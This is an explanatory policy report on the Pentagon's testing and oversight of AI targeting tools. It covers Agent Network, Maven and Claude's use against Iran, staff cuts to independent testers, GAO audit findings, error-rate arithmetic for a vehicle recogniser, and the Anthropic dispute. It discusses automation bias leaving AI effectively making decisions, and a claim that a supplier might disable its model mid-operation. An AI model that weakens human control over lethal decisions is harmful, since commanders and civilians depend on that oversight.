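On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The programme "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads it together with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI, and Palantir. Palantir's command-and-control work underlies the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, so a tool that builds on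 it could spread quickly.

The launch announcement's only sentence about testing promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement gives no methods, pass marks or results. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the head of the AI office, mentioned the programme but did not describe how it would be tested. The January strategy required a first demonstration within six months and monthly progress reports that focus on how fast projects deploy and update their systems.

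Existing Pentagon guidance may not cover Agent Network. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act," and Agent Network, as announced, is such an aid. The department's manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, which the agents probably use. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems may still apply.

The Pentagon may have tested Agent Network thoroughly in secret, and it has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses. It could still disclose which role the tests cover, which changes would trigger new ones and how long the results remain valid. The number of agents in use adds to the difficulty. Stanley counted more than 60,000 on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every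 agent performs is a major challenge.

The promise that commanders remain in charge of every decision is also hard to check. The agents select what to search for and which options to show, which limits what a commander can choose. Automation bias makes those options more persuasive. Richard and colleagues argue that once people approve almost every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. They want forces to record how often and why operators reject recommendations. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published such figures for Agent Network.

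## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field the system

A force will usually have to decide whether to use a system before testers have all the evidence they want. Suppose a brigade asks for the recogniser after it has labelled 900 civilian vehicles without an error, but the buyer requires 2,995. An official then has to refuse, approve, or approve with limits.

### Who decides, and under which rules

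American testers report their findings but don't approve systems for use. An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a programme moves to its next stage. By law, a major weapons programme can't enter full-rate production until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has reported to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The director can't stop a programme, although a critical report can embarrass the people running it.

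The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI lists much of the evidence this official should receive. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and write down what would trigger new tests after fielding. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include poisoned data and deceptive inputs. But the manual sets no general pass mark, so two officials could read the same report on the recogniser and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

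A separate directive, 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the 2023 version, senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The recogniser only labels vehicles for an analyst, so it falls outside these reviews. If engineers put the same software, with the same error rate, in a drone that strikes whatever it labels a tank, the reviews would apply.

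Lawyers also review new weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review. One question is whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military target. Lawyers can't answer that for a strike drone without knowing how often it mistakes a bus for a tank, and in what conditions. A tool that only advises an analyst may not count as a weapon, so it might not be reviewed even though its labels influence whom the force attacks.

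These rules were still in place in mid-2026, but they may soon change. The manual was still on the official list in July. That month, Tan argued for updating the definitions of autonomous weapons in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which suggests that they were still in use. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reported that the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026.

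The manual and the directive are also department policy, not statute, so the board set up under the January 2026 strategy could waive much of the manual, but not the law on full-rate production.

### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office, known as DOT&E, to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News reports that the office had been overseeing more than 230 weapon systems and that its research contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, also decided to cut staff.

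GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including programmes outside their expertise. Fast-track programmes receive especially little attention. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

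The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so weapons can still be tested with a smaller DOT&E. But the services also want the weapons they test, which is why Congress created DOT&E as an independent office in 1983. Fewer independent reviewers are less likely to challenge a service's optimistic reading of its own results. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

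Outsiders can also check less of the evidence. By August 2026 DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office from CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that experts then urged the office to publish as much as its predecessor had.

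### What the October 2026 audit found

The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's October audit. Officials thought the real total was probably higher (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The department's central office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts and didn't expect to fill the rest. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

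Six of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The guidance asks teams to identify risks, so the four teams that had found none may deserve more attention. Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidance would help them follow it, according to NPR. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the guidance is a memo, not a binding department instruction.

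Some of the obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) says the Marine Corps reported that the tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four of the surveyed organisations had problems they thought the council could have helped with.

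GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so the answers do not generalize to all 378. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, and practice may have changed since. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October 2026.

### Better than what?

After the recogniser labels 900 civilian vehicles without error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it mistakes fewer than about 1 in 300 civilian vehicles for military ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what the official compares it with.

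| Standard | Error rate to beat | Error-free vehicles needed | Are 900 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's average analyst | 1 in 200 | 598 | Yes |
| The unit's best analyst | 1 in 500 | 1,497 | No |
| The written requirement | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | No |

The recogniser may still meet the requirement, but one that only just fails it, with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, would process 900 vehicles without an error 41 per cent of the time.

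The comparison with analysts is fair only if testers measured both in the same conditions. In the earlier example, the recogniser's error rate was 0.05 per cent by day and 1 per cent at dusk. By day, it would have a 64 per cent chance of labelling 900 vehicles without an error. If the analysts' error rate at dusk is 0.5 per cent, a unit that relied on the daytime result would replace them with a recogniser that makes twice as many errors at dusk.

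The analysts' error rate is also an estimate. If it comes from five errors in 1,000 vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 85. A direct comparison still narrowly favours the recogniser. If the two were equally accurate, the analysts would make all five errors about 4 per cent of the time. With four errors, the figure would be nearly 8 per cent, and the recogniser's advantage would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

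A system with a lower error rate can also produce more errors if it examines more cases. Suppose an analyst can examine 200 civilian vehicles a day and gets one wrong. A recogniser that examines 2,000 and errs 1 time in 300 gets almost seven wrong. The brigade will also find more enemy vehicles, but it needs enough people to check the extra reports.

The 2026 American campaign against Iran shows how much AI can speed up targeting. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures don't measure accuracy. An error rate of 1 in 200 would have meant 65 strikes on the wrong target, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would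 have meant 13.

### The case for speed

The January 2026 strategy treats delay as a risk in its own right, and arithmetic can support this view. Suppose the drone's analysts, working without the recogniser, see 2,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly report 1 in 200, or ten a day. The recogniser would make fewer than seven errors a day at 1 in 300, the worst rate consistent with the test. If confirming the identity of another 2,095 vehicles takes 90 days, waiting for the full test causes about 300 extra false reports, for which the official who refuses the recogniser is also responsible.

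Fielding a system produces evidence that no test range can supply, such as how it performs in real smoke, with tired analysts and against an enemy who adapts. A force that delays fielding gets this evidence later than an opponent who doesn't.

The argument depends on a fair comparison and on somebody noticing the errors. It is strongest for the recogniser and other tools that replace people whose error rate is known. It is weaker where the existing method is slow but careful, or where one fault could cause a disaster. It also relies on testing taking a long time, which depends partly on how many testers a force employs.

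Evidence from the field could change the minds of people who favour deploying AI quickly. If units using month-old models attacked more wrong targets than units using older, better-tested ones, rapid deployment would be causing the deaths and mission failures it was meant to prevent. According to GAO, the strategy directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions, so the department could collect this evidence if it recorded errors as carefully as deployments.

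### The case for more evidence

Testers and auditors mostly ask for earlier and better testing, not for a halt. CNAS argues that operators should work alongside developers from the start, because mistakes are cheapest to correct early in development. It wants contracts to state which parts of a product use AI, because testers can't examine "hidden AI". It would also speed up testing by relaxing some safety rules for tests of uncrewed vehicles, since a crash would not kill a crew.

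The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in a 2023 report for the Air Force that the service had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Without one, each programme office has to invent its own tests, and officials can't easily compare results across programmes.

According to GAO, leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly as they design, but the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely lack this approach. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required testers to plan for continuing feedback from users.

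Kane and Chaudhry add that operators come to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and work around it. A rushed system may therefore arrive sooner but be used less. They also point to a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. In May the Pentagon had increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

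The weakness of this position is that testers can always ask for more, and a tester who approves a bad system is more likely to be blamed than one who delays a good one. Testers therefore need to say in advance what result would satisfy them. They should also demand less after a series of accurate predictions. If 20 systems went into service after short tests, and all 20 then performed within the predicted limits, testers would have much less reason to insist on long tests for similar systems.

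### The case against unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and situation. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General joined it in calling for new binding rules.

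The argument starts from a commander's duty to judge each attack separately. A system with an average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could still be wrong about every ambulance. Artillery shells also miss, but they scatter in a known pattern, so a commander can find out who is in that area before firing. A learned model may fail on a car with an unusual roof rack, and nobody may know this until it happens. A thousand drones running the same model may also all make that mistake, which would seldom happen with a thousand soldiers.

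Critics can reply that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree and that the Red Cross gives no number for "sufficiently". A strict reading could also leave forces using older weapons that kill more civilians. The Red Cross's proposed limits on place and time partly answer these objections. A commander doesn't need to predict how an anti-ship drone will classify a bus if the drone can operate only over open sea for 20 minutes. Such limits help less in a town, where civilians and targets are close together.

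Successful predictions of a weapon's behaviour would be more relevant to this position than a low average error rate, which is the wrong kind of evidence to change it. Testers could forecast how a weapon would behave in 50 places that were new to it, including which objects it would confuse, and publish the forecasts before the trials. If nearly all the forecasts were right, it would be harder to call the weapon unpredictable. But the proposed ban on targeting people also rests on an ethical objection to letting a machine make that decision, which no test result could answer.

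### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about what Claude was reliable enough to do. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused them.

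The surveillance clause concerned civil liberties, while the weapons clause was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

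The department held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to make of a product it has bought. Government lawyers also raised a different reliability concern in court, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the customer had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic denied that it could do this. A commander has good reason to worry about a tool that might stop working during a battle, whatever its error rate.

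On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

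The ruling concerned the department's power to exclude a supplier, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Neither side appears to have published tests of Claude in that role. "Any lawful use" doesn't settle the matter either, because a model may not perform well in every lawful use. Crane manufacturers state a maximum load for the same reason, and a customer who wants to lift more asks for evidence that the crane can take it. An AI supplier could likewise state the conditions its evidence covers, and the department could run its own tests before using the model outside them. They would still have to agree on who decides if the results were unclear.

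### A limited approval for the recogniser

The official considering the brigade's request can limit the recogniser's role to what the evidence supports. The test on 900 vehicles justifies using it as an adviser in the conditions the test covered, if the analysts' error rate was measured in the same conditions and a second analyst checks every military label. The test isn't enough to justify removing the second analyst, and it provides no support for connecting the recogniser to a weapon.

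The brigade would get the recogniser this month, and its use could provide many of the remaining 2,095 vehicles. To count them, somebody has to confirm what a random sample of them really were, including those the recogniser called civilian. If the brigade checks only the vehicles labelled military, it will find false alarms but miss any tanks mislabelled as civilian lorries.

Temporary approvals tend to become permanent, especially in a unit that depends on the tool. The approval should have an expiry date and state what result would end it sooner, such as three confirmed false labels in any 1,000 civilian vehicles. The unit should keep enough trained analysts to do the work without the recogniser, because an officer who has no other way to watch the valley will find it very hard to switch it off.
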